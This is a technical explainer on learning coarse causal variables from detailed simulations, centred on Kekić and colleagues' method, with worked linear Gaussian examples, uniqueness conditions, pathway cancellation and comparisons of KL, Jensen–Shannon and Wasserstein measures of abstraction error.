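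A left-out variable passes its noise on to every coarse variable it can reach without first going through a variable that some coarse variable already uses. If it reaches two coarse variables in this way, their noise terms are correlated. Massidda and colleagues prove that, when the detailed model has independent noise and no effects cancel exactly, the coarse noise terms are independent if and only if no left-out variable reaches two coarse variables in this way.

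Their remedy is to add only the coarse variables needed to eliminate such sharing. In one of their examples, a treatment and an outcome share three ancestors, but the first ancestor affects them only through the other two. A single new coarse variable computed from those two is therefore enough, and adding another for the first ancestor would be harmless but redundant.

Kekić and colleagues' formula handles a missing common cause differently, provided somebody has measured it. Take the two-variable example again and suppose that a variable $H$ with variance 1 produced the correlation:

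$$X=0.71H+E_1+i,\qquad Y=X+0.71H+E_2,$$

where $0.71$ stands for $\sqrt{0.5}$ and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent with variance 0.5. With $X$ as the only candidate cause, this is the failure described above. With both $X$ and $H$ in the candidate block, the formula gives $Z=X+0.71H$ and $\alpha=1$. The target is then $Z+E_2$, with noise that is independent of $Z$, and the match is exact under every shift.

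The coarse cause that gives an exact match is a mixture of $X$ and its confounder $H$, so its effect on $Y$ is not the effect of $X$ itself. Adding a separate coarse variable for $H$, as Massidda and colleagues would, keeps $X$ as it is but makes the coarse model larger. Which is better depends on whether a scientist cares about $X$ in particular or wants any variable that accounts for changes in $Y$.

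### How much depends on linearity and Gaussian noise

The exact match doesn't require Gaussian noise, because the identity $Y=\alpha Z+a^\top U_0$ doesn't depend on it. If the detailed model is linear and the two blocks have independent noise of any shape, the same $\tau_1$, $\omega_1$ and $\alpha$ give an exact match, as long as the coarse model's noise terms may have the corresponding shapes. Gaussian noise in the detailed model guarantees that the coarse noise is Gaussian too, and it is why observation alone couldn't rule out the sum.

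The linearity assumption is harder to drop. Let $X_1=U_1+i_1$ and $X_2=X_1^2+U_2+i_2$, and let the target be $Y=X_2+U_3$, with independent noise of variance 1. The obvious coarse cause is $X_2$, and $Y$ depends on it linearly. But $X_2$ isn't Gaussian, and a unit shift on $X_1$ raises its variance from 3 to 7, which a coarse shift can't reproduce because it changes only the mean.

In the 2025 paper, Kekić and colleagues identify a class of nonlinear models for which an exact coarse cause does exist. The candidate causes may influence each other through a nonlinear function $f$, so that $X_\Omega=f(X_\Omega)+U_\Omega+i$, and the target block may have a nonlinear function $h$ of its own:

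$$X_0=h(X_0)+B\big(X_\Omega-f(X_\Omega)\big)+U_0,\qquad Y=c^\top\big(X_0-h(X_0)\big).$$

With jointly Gaussian noise and independence between the blocks, the coarse cause $Z=c^\top B\,(X_\Omega-f(X_\Omega))$ and the coarse shift $c^\top B\,i$ are exact. Because $X_\Omega-f(X_\Omega)=U_\Omega+i$, the nonlinearity cancels before it reaches the target, leaving a linear Gaussian model in the noise.

This form doesn't restrict linear equations, since any matrix $A_{0\Omega}$ can be written as $B(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})$, and the formulas then reduce to the ones derived above. It does strongly restrict nonlinear equations, because the target may respond to each candidate cause only through the part that the other candidates don't explain. In the example with the square, $Y$ would have to depend on $X_2-X_1^2$ instead of $X_2$, a condition few real systems are likely to satisfy. Kekić and colleagues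 don't expect the class to cover every exact nonlinear case, and they use it mainly to generate test problems with a known answer.

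## When is the coarse cause unique, and when are there several?

The formula for $\tau_1$ gives one coarse cause that matches exactly, but a different one might match just as well. If so, the weights learned from experiments depend partly on where the algorithm happened to stop. According to Kekić and colleagues, the single coarse cause is unique up to rescaling if the experimenter shifts the candidate causes in enough different ways. A model with several coarse causes can also be unique, but only under a further condition on effects that cancel.

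### What rescaling leaves open

The formula fixes only the product $\alpha\tau_1$, so the units of $Z$ are arbitrary. Changing them alters neither the predictions for the target nor the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The scale factor may be negative, so the sign of a single coefficient isn't meaningful on its own either. In one experiment by Kekić and colleagues, four masses joined by springs move in a plane, and the target is the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal. The method learned one cause for each axis and the mechanism $Y\approx-0.226Z_1+0.220Z_2$. Motion along either axis adds to the diagonal speed, so the minus sign only shows that $Z_1$ has the opposite sign to motion along its axis. The product $\alpha\tau_1$ doesn't have this ambiguity, since it is always in the units of the target.

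The one exception to uniqueness is when the candidate causes have no effect on the target, because any combination of them then matches with $\alpha=0$. The uniqueness result for nonlinear models in the 2025 paper by Kekić and colleagues explicitly excludes this case, and it determines the coarse cause only up to scale and an added constant.

### How many shifts are enough

Let $N$ be the number of candidate causes. Kekić and colleagues offer two alternative conditions on the shifts:

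- The shifts come from a probability distribution that has a density and whose support covers a neighbourhood of zero, so that small shifts in every direction can occur.
- The case without intervention occurs with positive probability, and so do at least $N$ shifts that are linearly independent.

Independent Gaussian shifts on every candidate satisfy the first condition. The second suits an experimenter who can afford only a fixed list of experiments.

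To see what goes wrong with a shorter list, put the $m$ shifts side by side as the columns of a matrix $S$. Write $M=(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}$ for the total effects among the candidates, and $t=A_{0\Omega}^\top a$ for the correct value of $\alpha\tau_1$. The two models agree on the mean of the target under all $m$ shifts if

$$(\alpha\tau_1-t)^\top MS=0 .$$

If $S$ has $N$ independent columns, $MS$ has a right inverse, so the bracket must be zero. With $m<N$ independent shifts, the bracket only has to be orthogonal to $m$ vectors, which leaves $N-m$ directions free.

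Suppose the experimenter in the four-variable chain from the previous section can shift $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not $X_3$. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.4&0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad MS=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors orthogonal to both columns of $MS$ are the multiples of $(0,-0.8,1)$. Since $t=(0,0,2)$, the means agree for every coarse cause of the form

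$$\alpha\tau_1=(0,\;1.6s,\;2(1-s)),$$

where $s$ can be any number. Setting $s=0$ gives $X_3$, and $s=1$ gives $X_2$.

An exact match also requires the right joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ when nobody intervenes. With the cause in units of the target, the coarse slope is 1, so the observed slope must be 1 as well. It is actually

$$\frac{3.2+4(1-s)}{3.2+4(1-s)^2},$$

which equals 1 only for $s=0$ and $s=1$. The even mixture has an observed slope of 1.24, and with the best residual variance it leaves a mismatch of about 0.06 nats under every shift. So the line of candidates shrinks to two points, and both are exact.

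### A mediator that nobody shifts

Proposition D.2 of Kekić and colleagues shows that if the shifted variables affect the target only through unshifted variables, at least two different coarse causes match exactly. The proof moves the boundary between the blocks. An unshifted mediator can be grouped with the candidate causes or treated as part of the target's mechanism, and the formula for $\tau_1$ applies either way.

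$X_3$ is the better predictor, leaving 1 of the target's variance of 8.2 unexplained, while $X_2$ leaves 5. But the experimenter can act on $X_2$, and Kekić and colleagues prefer it for causal interpretation. With $X_3$ as the cause, $\tau_1$ puts all its weight on a variable that has no meaningful weight in $\omega_1$, because the shift of $X_3$ is always zero.

Someone who expects to be able to intervene on $X_3$ later has another reason to choose it as the coarse cause. A unit shift on $X_3$ raises the target by 2 but doesn't change $X_2$, so the coarse model built on $X_2$ is wrong by 0.4 nats under that shift. The coarse model built on $X_3$ stays exact once its intervention map includes the shift.

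Mediators aren't the only variables that cause this trouble. Writing the two solutions in terms of the noise makes the pattern easier to see:

$$2X_3=0.8U_1+1.6U_2+2U_3,\qquad 1.6X_2=0.8U_1+1.6U_2 .$$

For each shifted variable, the weight on its noise must equal the variable's total effect on the target. For a single unshifted variable with independent noise, the observed slope allows only two weights, the variable's total effect or zero. With zero weight, the noise becomes part of the residual. If the experimenter could shift $X_2$ and $X_3$ but not $X_1$, giving $U_1$ zero weight would yield a second exact cause, $2X_3-0.8X_1=1.6U_2+2U_3$, though few people would think of this combination as a cause.

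With two unshifted variables, there is a continuous family of exact coarse causes. If only $X_1$ receives shifts, the weights $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the other two noise terms need only satisfy $w_2(1.6-w_2)+w_3(2-w_3)=0$. This equation describes a circle, and every point on it gives an exact coarse cause, including $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$.

A similar requirement appears in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), which presents a method for finding a target's direct causes by checking which predictors keep the same relation to it across experiments. One of its guarantees for linear Gaussian models requires at least one separate intervention on every variable except the target. According to the paper, intervening on some of the target's ancestors should often be enough in practice.

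Since $N$ is the number of detailed variables, a simulation with thousands of candidates needs thousands of independent shifts for this guarantee. In work on recovering hidden causal variables from measurements, the number of interventions needed depends instead on the number of hidden variables. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows that $d$ interventions, each on a single variable, are sufficient for $d$ hidden variables and, in the worst case, necessary. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) recovers the hidden variables up to scale and relabelling with a number of interventions that grows only like $\log d$, by intervening on several variables at once.

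Shifting several candidates at once doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed to identify the coarse cause, because each shift adds only one equation for the target's mean, however many variables it moves. Lee and colleagues get many equations from each experiment because they use interventions that cut variables off from their causes and compare whole covariance matrices.

### Several coarse causes

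A single coarse cause can lump together influences that have nothing to do with each other. Take two short branches, with independent noise of variance 1:

$$X_1=U_1+i_1,\quad X_2=0.5X_1+U_2+i_2,\quad X_3=U_3+i_3,\quad X_4=0.5X_3+U_4+i_4,$$

$$Y=2X_2+X_4+U_5 .$$

The formula gives the single cause $2X_2+X_4$. A coarse model with two causes, $Z_1=X_2$ and $Z_2=X_4$, is also exact, and more informative because it separates shifts that act through one branch from shifts that act through the other.

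With several causes, the coarse mechanism is $Y=\sum_k\alpha_kZ_k+\beta+R_0$. Kekić and colleagues require the causes to be independent. Each cause must also come from its own group of candidates and respond only to shifts within that group. If such a model is exact, the weighted sum $\sum_k\alpha_kZ_k$ is an exact single cause, which is unique when there are enough shifts. Exact models with several causes can then differ only in how they divide that single cause.

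A cut works if shifts on one group's variables don't change another group's coarse cause. This means $\tau_k^\top M_{kl}=0$ for every pair of different groups $k$ and $l$, where $M_{kl}$ is the block of $M$ with the total effects of group $l$ on group $k$. In the example these blocks are zero. If $X_1$ also affected $X_4$, a shift on $X_1$ would move both coarse causes, although $X_1$ can belong to only one group, and the two causes would share the noise $U_1$. Only the single cause would still be exact.

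If no effects cancel, the finest partition is simple to find. Two variables with weight in $\tau_1$ go in the same group whenever some candidate influences both, and each remaining candidate then joins the group it influences. Every other valid partition merges some of these groups, so the finest one is unique. A partition with fewer coarse causes than the maximum may not be unique. For example, three separate branches can be reduced to two coarse causes by merging any of the three pairs, and all three results match exactly.

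### When pathways cancel

Pathways from a variable to the target cancel when their effects add up to zero. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes a well-known case from Hesslow. Contraceptive pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis, and the two effects could cancel.

There is still a single coarse cause in this case. If the pill has a direct effect of 1, changes pregnancy by $-0.5$, and pregnancy has an effect of 2, then $\tau_1=(1,2)$ and $\omega_1=(0,2)$. The coarse model correctly predicts that shifting pill use does not change the risk.

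With several causes, cancellation can destroy uniqueness. Let $X_1=U_1+i_1$ and let three variables copy it with independent noise:

$$X_k=X_1+U_k+i_k\quad(k=2,3,4),\qquad Y=X_2-X_3-X_4+U_5 .$$

Since $X_1$ influences all three, the rule above would put everything in one group. But $X_1$ drops out of the difference $X_2-X_3=U_2-U_3+i_2-i_3$, and it drops out of $X_2-X_4$ in the same way. This makes two different cuts possible:

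| Groups | Coarse causes | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| $\{X_1,X_4\}$ and $\{X_2,X_3\}$ | $Z_1=X_4,\; Z_2=X_2-X_3$ | $Y=-Z_1+Z_2+U_5$ |
| $\{X_1,X_3\}$ and $\{X_2,X_4\}$ | $Z_1=X_3,\; Z_2=X_2-X_4$ | $Y=-Z_1+Z_2+U_5$ |

Both models are exact under every shift, and no model with three causes is. In the first, $X_1$ acts on the target through $X_4$, and in the second, through $X_3$. In the detailed model, $X_1$ acts through all three variables. More data from shifts can't distinguish the two models, since both divergences are zero. The total effect of $X_1$ on the target is $-1$, so a check for total effects of zero would miss this ambiguity. The condition has to cover every subset of the paths.

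Kekić and colleagues regard the absence of cancellation as generic, and exact cancellation does have probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution. Near-cancellation is more of a worry, because an algorithm working from a limited sample could easily choose an inexact cut. For example, if the effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ is 0.9 instead of 1, only the second cut is exact, but the first is wrong by just 0.004 nats after a unit shift on $X_1$.

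Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) studied how often linear Gaussian models come close to hiding a causal link in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. They drew coefficients uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and found that the share of models that nearly hide a link can be surprisingly large, even with 10 variables, about two neighbours each and a correlation threshold of 0.01. Their measure also counts weak correlations that remain after conditioning on other variables, so it probably overstates the risk for coarse causes.

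Random coefficients may also be the wrong model for many real systems. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue that cancellation is very likely in evolved or engineered systems, because stability often depends on it. In their example, one gene affects another directly and through a third gene, which compensates when the first is suppressed.

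Similar cancellation can occur in trained neural networks. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, examined a neuron in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the network's score for that digit, because strong positive and negative effects cancelled among its 16,384 downstream paths. They picked the neuron partly because its activity was a poor guide to its contribution, so the case doesn't show how common such cancellation is.

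### Learning two branches

Kekić and colleagues tested whether their algorithm could find two causes on its own. They built linear Gaussian models with 10 variables, in which two separate chains lead to the target, and drew 20 sets of coefficients between $-1$ and $1$. The noise terms and the shifts were independent Gaussians with variance 1.

Minimising the divergence alone would not have separated the chains. In the example with two short branches, $X_2$ and $X_4$ both have variance 1.25, so their sum and difference are uncorrelated and, being Gaussian, independent. Since

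$$2X_2+X_4=1.5\,(X_2+X_4)+0.5\,(X_2-X_4),$$

a coarse model with the sum and the difference as its causes has the right distribution under every shift. It breaks only the rule that each cause must have its own group of variables. That rule is hard to build into an algorithm that improves its weights by small steps, because a variable either belongs to a group or doesn't. Kekić and colleagues therefore let every cause use every variable and add a penalty for overlap. For two causes it is

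$$\frac{|\tau_1|^\top|\tau_2|}{\|\tau_1\|\,\|\tau_2\|}+\frac{|\omega_1|^\top|\omega_2|}{\|\omega_1\|\,\|\omega_2\|},$$

where $|\tau_k|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The penalty is 0 for the two separate branches and 2 for the sum and difference.

The algorithm can also avoid overlap by giving all the weight to one cause and leaving the other unused. A balancing penalty discourages this:

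$$\frac{\sqrt{\|\alpha_1\tau_1\|^2+\|\alpha_2\tau_2\|^2}}{\|\alpha_1\tau_1\|+\|\alpha_2\tau_2\|}+\frac{\sqrt{\|\alpha_1\omega_1\|^2+\|\alpha_2\omega_2\|^2}}{\|\alpha_1\omega_1\|+\|\alpha_2\omega_2\|}.$$

Each fraction is 1 if one cause has all the weight and about 0.71 if the two causes have equal weight. For the separate branches, each fraction is 0.75 because one branch has twice the effect of the other.

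With both penalties, the learned causes corresponded to the two chains. Within each chain, $\tau$ concentrated on the direct cause of the target and $\omega$ spread over all the variables, as the formula predicts. Training sometimes got stuck, so for each model Kekić and colleagues ran it from 10 random initializations and kept the run with the lowest total loss on held-out data. They report weights averaged over the 20 models, which could hide a few failures.

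The evidence that the penalties matter comes from the four masses on springs. Without penalties, the horizontal velocities near the end of the simulation appeared in both causes. However, the balancing penalty favours an even split whether or not the system has two separate causes. A modeller who asks for two causes when there is only one may therefore get an even split that matches the detailed model less well than the single cause would.

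## How is partial agreement measured and learned?

Outside the special models of the last two sections, an exact coarse cause usually doesn't exist. Even where one does, a learning algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and needs some measure of whether each change is an improvement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence provides one for a single intervention. Kekić and colleagues average it over interventions and call the result the *consistency loss*:

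$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb E_{i\sim P(i)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P^{(i)}(Z,Y)\,\big\|\,P^{(\omega(i))}(Z,Y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat P^{(i)}$ is the push-forward distribution under the shift $i$, and the modeller chooses $P(i)$, a distribution over shifts. The loss is zero only if the transformation is exact for almost every shift drawn from $P(i)$.

### Splitting the loss into cause and mechanism

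A joint probability is the probability of $z$ times the probability of $y$ given $z$. The logarithm of a ratio of joint probabilities is therefore a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\hat P^{(i)}(z,y)}{P^{(\omega(i))}(z,y)}=\ln\frac{\hat P^{(i)}(z)}{P^{(\omega(i))}(z)}+\ln\frac{\hat P^{(i)}(y\mid z)}{P(y\mid z)} .$$

Averaging both sides over values drawn from $\hat P^{(i)}$, and then over shifts, gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P^{(i)}(Z)\,\|\,P^{(\omega(i))}(Z)\big)}_{\text{cause term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_i\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\hat P^{(i)}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P^{(i)}(Y\mid z)\,\|\,P(Y\mid z)\big)}_{\text{mechanism term}} .$$

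No coarse intervention acts on the target, so the coarse mechanism $P(Y\mid z)$ has no superscript, and the same mechanism has to fit every experiment. The mechanism term tests this fit only at values of $z$ that the detailed model produces.

Factoring the joint distribution the other way, with $Y$ first and then $Z$ given $Y$, also splits the divergence into two nonnegative terms. The first is the divergence between the two distributions of $Y$. The consistency loss is therefore an upper bound on the average error in the target alone, which Kekić and colleagues call the causal relevance loss.

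The method doesn't minimise the error in the target directly, even though the target is what the modeller wants to explain, because almost any choice of cause could fit the target's distribution. In the four-variable chain with coefficients 0.5, 0.8 and 2, setting $Z=X_1$, $\alpha=0.8$, a residual variance of 7.56 and intervention weights $(1,\,2,\,2.5)$ gives the right distribution of $Y$ under every shift. But the coarse model also predicts that a unit shift on $X_3$ raises $X_1$ by 2.5, when the shift actually leaves $X_1$ unchanged. The cause term for that shift is about 3.1 nats.

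### The formula for one Gaussian cause

With Gaussian distributions and one coarse cause, the loss depends only on means, variances and a covariance. For the detailed model under shift $i$, write $m_Z$ and $m_Y$ for the means of cause and target, $s_Z^2$ for the variance of the cause, $b$ for the slope of $Y$ on $Z$, and $v$ for the variance of $Y$ given $Z$. The coarse model has mean $\mu_Z+\omega_1^\top i$ and variance $\sigma_Z^2$ for the cause, and slope $\alpha$, constant $\beta$ and noise variance $\sigma_0^2$ for the mechanism. The cause term is

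$$\frac12\,\mathbb E_i\left[\frac{(\mu_Z+\omega_1^\top i-m_Z)^2}{\sigma_Z^2}+\frac{s_Z^2}{\sigma_Z^2}-\ln\frac{s_Z^2}{\sigma_Z^2}-1\right],$$

and the mechanism term is

$$\frac12\,\mathbb E_i\left[\frac{(\alpha m_Z+\beta-m_Y)^2+(\alpha-b)^2s_Z^2}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{v}{\sigma_0^2}-\ln\frac{v}{\sigma_0^2}-1\right].$$

The first fraction in the cause term penalises an intervention map that moves the cause by the wrong amount. The rest of that term penalises a wrong variance, including one that changes between interventions. In the mechanism term, the first square is the error in the target's mean at the average value of the cause. The second square is the error in the slope, which matters more when the cause varies widely.

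Both of these errors are divided by $\sigma_0^2$, so adding noise to the coarse model reduces the penalty for predicting the wrong mean, while the penalty for the extra noise grows only logarithmically.

### How extra noise hides a wrong cause

Suppose a modeller of the chain picks $Z=X_2$, and an experimenter shifts only $X_3$, by an amount $i_3$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The shift doesn't affect $X_2$, so the intervention map sends it to zero and the cause term is zero. The target does respond:

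$$Y=1.6Z+2i_3+2U_3+U_4 .$$

Given $Z=z$, the target has mean $1.6z+2i_3$ and variance 5, while a coarse model fitted without interventions keeps the mean at $1.6z$. As in the previous section, a unit shift produces a divergence of 0.4 nats. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, and $i_3^2$ averages 1, so the mechanism term is also 0.4 nats. Changing the slope can't reduce this term, because the shift doesn't move the coarse cause.

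Changing the noise variance does help. As a function of $\sigma_0^2$, the mechanism term is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{4+5}{\sigma_0^2}+\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{5}-1\right],$$

which is smallest at $\sigma_0^2=9$, where it equals $\tfrac12\ln(9/5)\approx0.29$ nats. The new variance is the true 5 plus the 4 that the shifts contribute, so the coarse model now treats the experimenter's deliberate changes as if they were chance. It fits large shifts better (0.96 nats instead of 1.6 for a shift of two units) and the undisturbed system worse (0.07 nats instead of zero).

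Pooling all the runs without recording the shifts would hide the mismatch, because the pooled distribution of $Y$ given $Z=z$ is exactly $\mathcal N(1.6z,9)$. The loss stays above zero only because it compares the models separately for each shift. The remaining 0.29 nats is the information that the size of the shift gives about the target once $Z$ is known.

The effect is much larger with stronger shifts. If $i_3$ has variance 100, the mechanism term is 40 nats when the noise variance is kept at 5, but only 2.2 nats after refitting. TCR also learns the noise variance, so a modeller should compare the fitted value with the target's variance under a single fixed shift. In the chain, the fitted value would be 9 and the variance under a fixed shift would be 5, which would reveal the error.

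### Averaging over different interventions

The ranking of imperfect causes depends on $P(i)$. The table gives the consistency loss in nats for four coarse causes of the chain, each with its best intervention map, slope and noise variance. Each shift is standard normal.

| Coarse cause | Shifts on $X_1$ only | Shifts on $X_3$ only | Independent shifts on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
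| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| $X_1+X_2+X_3$ | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| $X_2-2.5X_1$ | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Only $X_3$ is exact in every case. $X_2$ is exact if the experimenter shifts only $X_1$, but it is the worst of the four if the experimenter shifts only $X_3$.

The last row is the strangest because $X_2-2.5X_1$ is uncorrelated with the target when nobody intervenes, but under shifts on $X_3$ it has a lower loss than $X_2$, which is a cause of the target. This happens because a coarse model that predicts little leaves the target with a wide distribution, so the same error in the mean amounts to fewer standard deviations.

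Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) give an extreme example of this in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*. A coarse model in which smoking affects health has an error of about 0.385 relative to a larger model of lung cancer, while a coarse model with a single variable has an error of zero because it makes no causal predictions that could fail. They therefore propose also measuring information loss, by translating the coarse model's predictions back into the detailed variables and comparing them there. In TCR the modeller fixes the target in advance, which rules out the one-variable model but not a preference for a vague cause over an informative one, as the table shows.

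Kekić and colleagues consider the dependence on $P(i)$ useful because a modeller can make the most relevant interventions more likely and steer the method towards a cause that accounts for them. That seems right when the modeller knows which interventions matter. Because of this dependence, though, a loss of 0.1 nats cannot be interpreted without knowing which shifts were averaged over and how large they were.

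### Learning the cause from simulations

The linear TCR algorithm needs a simulator, a way to add shifts to its variables, and a chosen target. The modeller doesn't have to know the matrix $A$ or even which variables affect which. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of shifts from $P(i)$ and collect simulated runs under each one.
2. Apply the current summary map to the runs, and compute the means, variances and covariance of $Z$ and $Y$ separately for each shift.
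3. Put these into the Gaussian formula to get the loss.
4. Change $\tau_1$, $\omega_1$ and the parameters of the coarse model by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

In their experiments, Kekić and colleagues ran all the simulations before training and reused them. They used 70% for training and split the rest between validation and testing. When there were several causes, they added the overlap and balancing penalties that separated the two chains in the previous section.

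Their first test used 20 random linear Gaussian models, for which the formula from Proposition 3.4 gives the right answer. They drew the coefficients, noise and shifts as in the two-branch experiment and trained on 10,000 simulated paths. They compared the learned $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ with the formula by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The learned weights converged to the analytic solution. This is good evidence that the optimisation works, at least in models like these, where every assumption of the theory holds.

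A harder case is a ball rolling in a double well, which has two valleys with a hump between them. Friction is strong enough that the ball either stays in the left valley or crosses the hump once and stays in the right one. Kekić and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 101 time points each. At every time point they added a random shift to the ball's velocity, as well as some smaller noise. The target is positive if the ball ends up on the right and negative if it ends up on the left.

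The learned cause increases with the ball's speed to the right and with how far right the ball is just before it reaches the hump. So it roughly measures whether the ball has enough momentum to get across. The ball's position near the end of the run would predict the outcome better, but the method put its weight on the time before the outcome is settled. One reason is probably that the variance of the late position depends on the intervention. A push that makes a crossing certain removes most of the spread between the valleys, and no shift in the coarse model can reproduce that.

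The four masses on springs from the previous section also test whether the learned weights are physically correct. The masses are 0.5, 0.83, 0.17 and 1.5, and each receives random velocity shifts of similar size at every time step. A heavier mass gains more momentum from the same change in velocity, so a shift on the heaviest should affect the centre of mass almost nine times as much as a shift on the lightest. The learned intervention weights were proportional to the masses, although the inputs contained only velocities and shifts.

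In another experiment, eight equal masses formed two groups of four with no spring between the groups, and the target was the horizontal speed of the common centre of mass. The two learned causes corresponded to the two groups, and the method gave the irrelevant vertical velocities almost no weight. The spring experiments are more persuasive than the random linear models because nobody programmed the coarse variables into the simulator. However, any physicist would already know the right answers for these systems, and all of the experiments needed thousands of runs, which Kekić and colleagues acknowledge could be impractical for large simulations.

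### What means and variances miss

The double well isn't Gaussian, so the formula gives only part of the true loss there. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, and its average depends only on means and covariances. Let $G^{(i)}$ be the Gaussian with the same means and covariances as $\hat P^{(i)}$. If the coarse model is Gaussian, then for each shift

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P^{(i)}\|P^{(\omega(i))}\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(G^{(i)}\|P^{(\omega(i))}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P^{(i)}\|G^{(i)}\big).$$

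The algorithm minimises the first term on the right and ignores the second, so its loss can be much lower than the true divergence but never higher. Suppose the target has two equally likely narrow peaks at $-0.98$ and $0.98$, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the loss is zero when the coarse model is a standard normal distribution. The true divergence is about 0.92 nats, and the target almost never takes values near 0, where the coarse model's density is highest.

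The second term also depends on $\tau_1$, because some combinations of the detailed variables are closer to Gaussian than others. Minimising the first term alone can therefore select a different cause from the one that minimises the whole loss. A modeller can check for this by plotting the push-forward distribution next to the coarse one for a few shifts, as Kekić and colleagues do for the double well. They want more flexible maps for complex simulations, and a later nonlinear version of the method provides some of that flexibility.

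### Worst cases and other distances

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, judge a coarse model by its worst intervention, since an average over interventions can hide a large error in one of them. They start with a metric on the coarse variables, such as the absolute error in $Y$. For each intervention, they average the distance between the two models' outcomes over matched noise, then take the largest of these averages. They use the matching between detailed and coarse noise that gives the smallest result.

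Their definitions are for hard interventions on models with finitely many possible values, but the idea carries over to the chain. If $Z=X_2$ and shifts on $X_3$ can be as large as 2, the worst error is 4 units of $Y$. Extra noise can't reduce this error, since an average absolute error is never smaller than the error in the mean. This guarantee comes from the metric and has little to do with taking the worst case. If we measure the worst case by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, raising the noise variance from 5 to 21 reduces it from 1.6 nats to 0.72.

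The worst case can also be too strict. If shifts are normally distributed, there is no largest one, and the worst error in the chain is infinite. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. One could do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody who turns on a heater intends that. They therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. The measure then averages over those ways and takes the worst case only over coarse interventions.

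Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to starting from a metric because the modeller must decide how much errors in each coarse variable matter before knowing whether those variables are any good. They add that a modeller who knows the task well enough to decide this could test the coarse model on the task instead. Beckers and colleagues accept that the choice of metric depends on the application. The chain is a case where choosing one seems worthwhile, because a metric in the target's units reveals an error that noise would otherwise hide.

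Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides which of two distributions a value is drawn from, the divergence is the amount of information the value gives about the toss. The distance is never more than 1, even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

Rischel and Weichwald prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance mainly because, when someone simplifies a model in stages, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps. Kullback–Leibler divergence has no such guarantee. For example, with three Gaussians of variance 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.5 nats for each step but 2 nats between the first and the last. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, and a modeller removes their influence one at a time. The Kullback–Leibler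 divergences are 0.22 and 0.39 for the steps but 1.52 overall. The Jensen–Shannon distances are 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 overall.

*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) and *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) both deal with variables that take finitely many values, and measure disagreement by the largest Jensen–Shannon distance over a chosen set of interventions. Kekić and colleagues instead chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it has a formula for Gaussian distributions, but in doing so they lost the guarantee about stages.

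### Allowing for changes in the noise

All of these measures take the noise distribution as given, so a summary map learned in one environment may fail in another where the noise is different. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, look for a linear summary map that works for every noise distribution close to the observed one. The modeller supplies the causal graphs of both models and the intervention map. The method, DiRoCA, chooses the summary matrix $T$ to minimise the average error over interventions under the worst noise distribution within a certain radius of the observed one.

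They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability around. For Gaussians in one dimension,

$$W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 .$$

Their Gaussian version also uses this distance to compare the two models' predictions. Inflating the noise can lower the Kullback–Leibler divergence but not this distance. For the wrong cause $X_2$ in the chain, the best noise variance for the mechanism would stay at 5.

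For the version that works from samples, Felekis and colleagues prove a bound on the worst-case loss:

$$\text{worst-case loss}\;\le\;\mathbb E_i\Big[\big(r_h+e_i(T)+r_\ell\,\|T\|_2\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $e_i(T)$ is the error under intervention $i$ on the original data, and $r_\ell$ and $r_h$ limit how far the noise may move in the detailed and coarse models. The norm $\|T\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $T$ can stretch a vector. Large weights in the summary map amplify disturbances in the detailed model, so robustness favours small weights.

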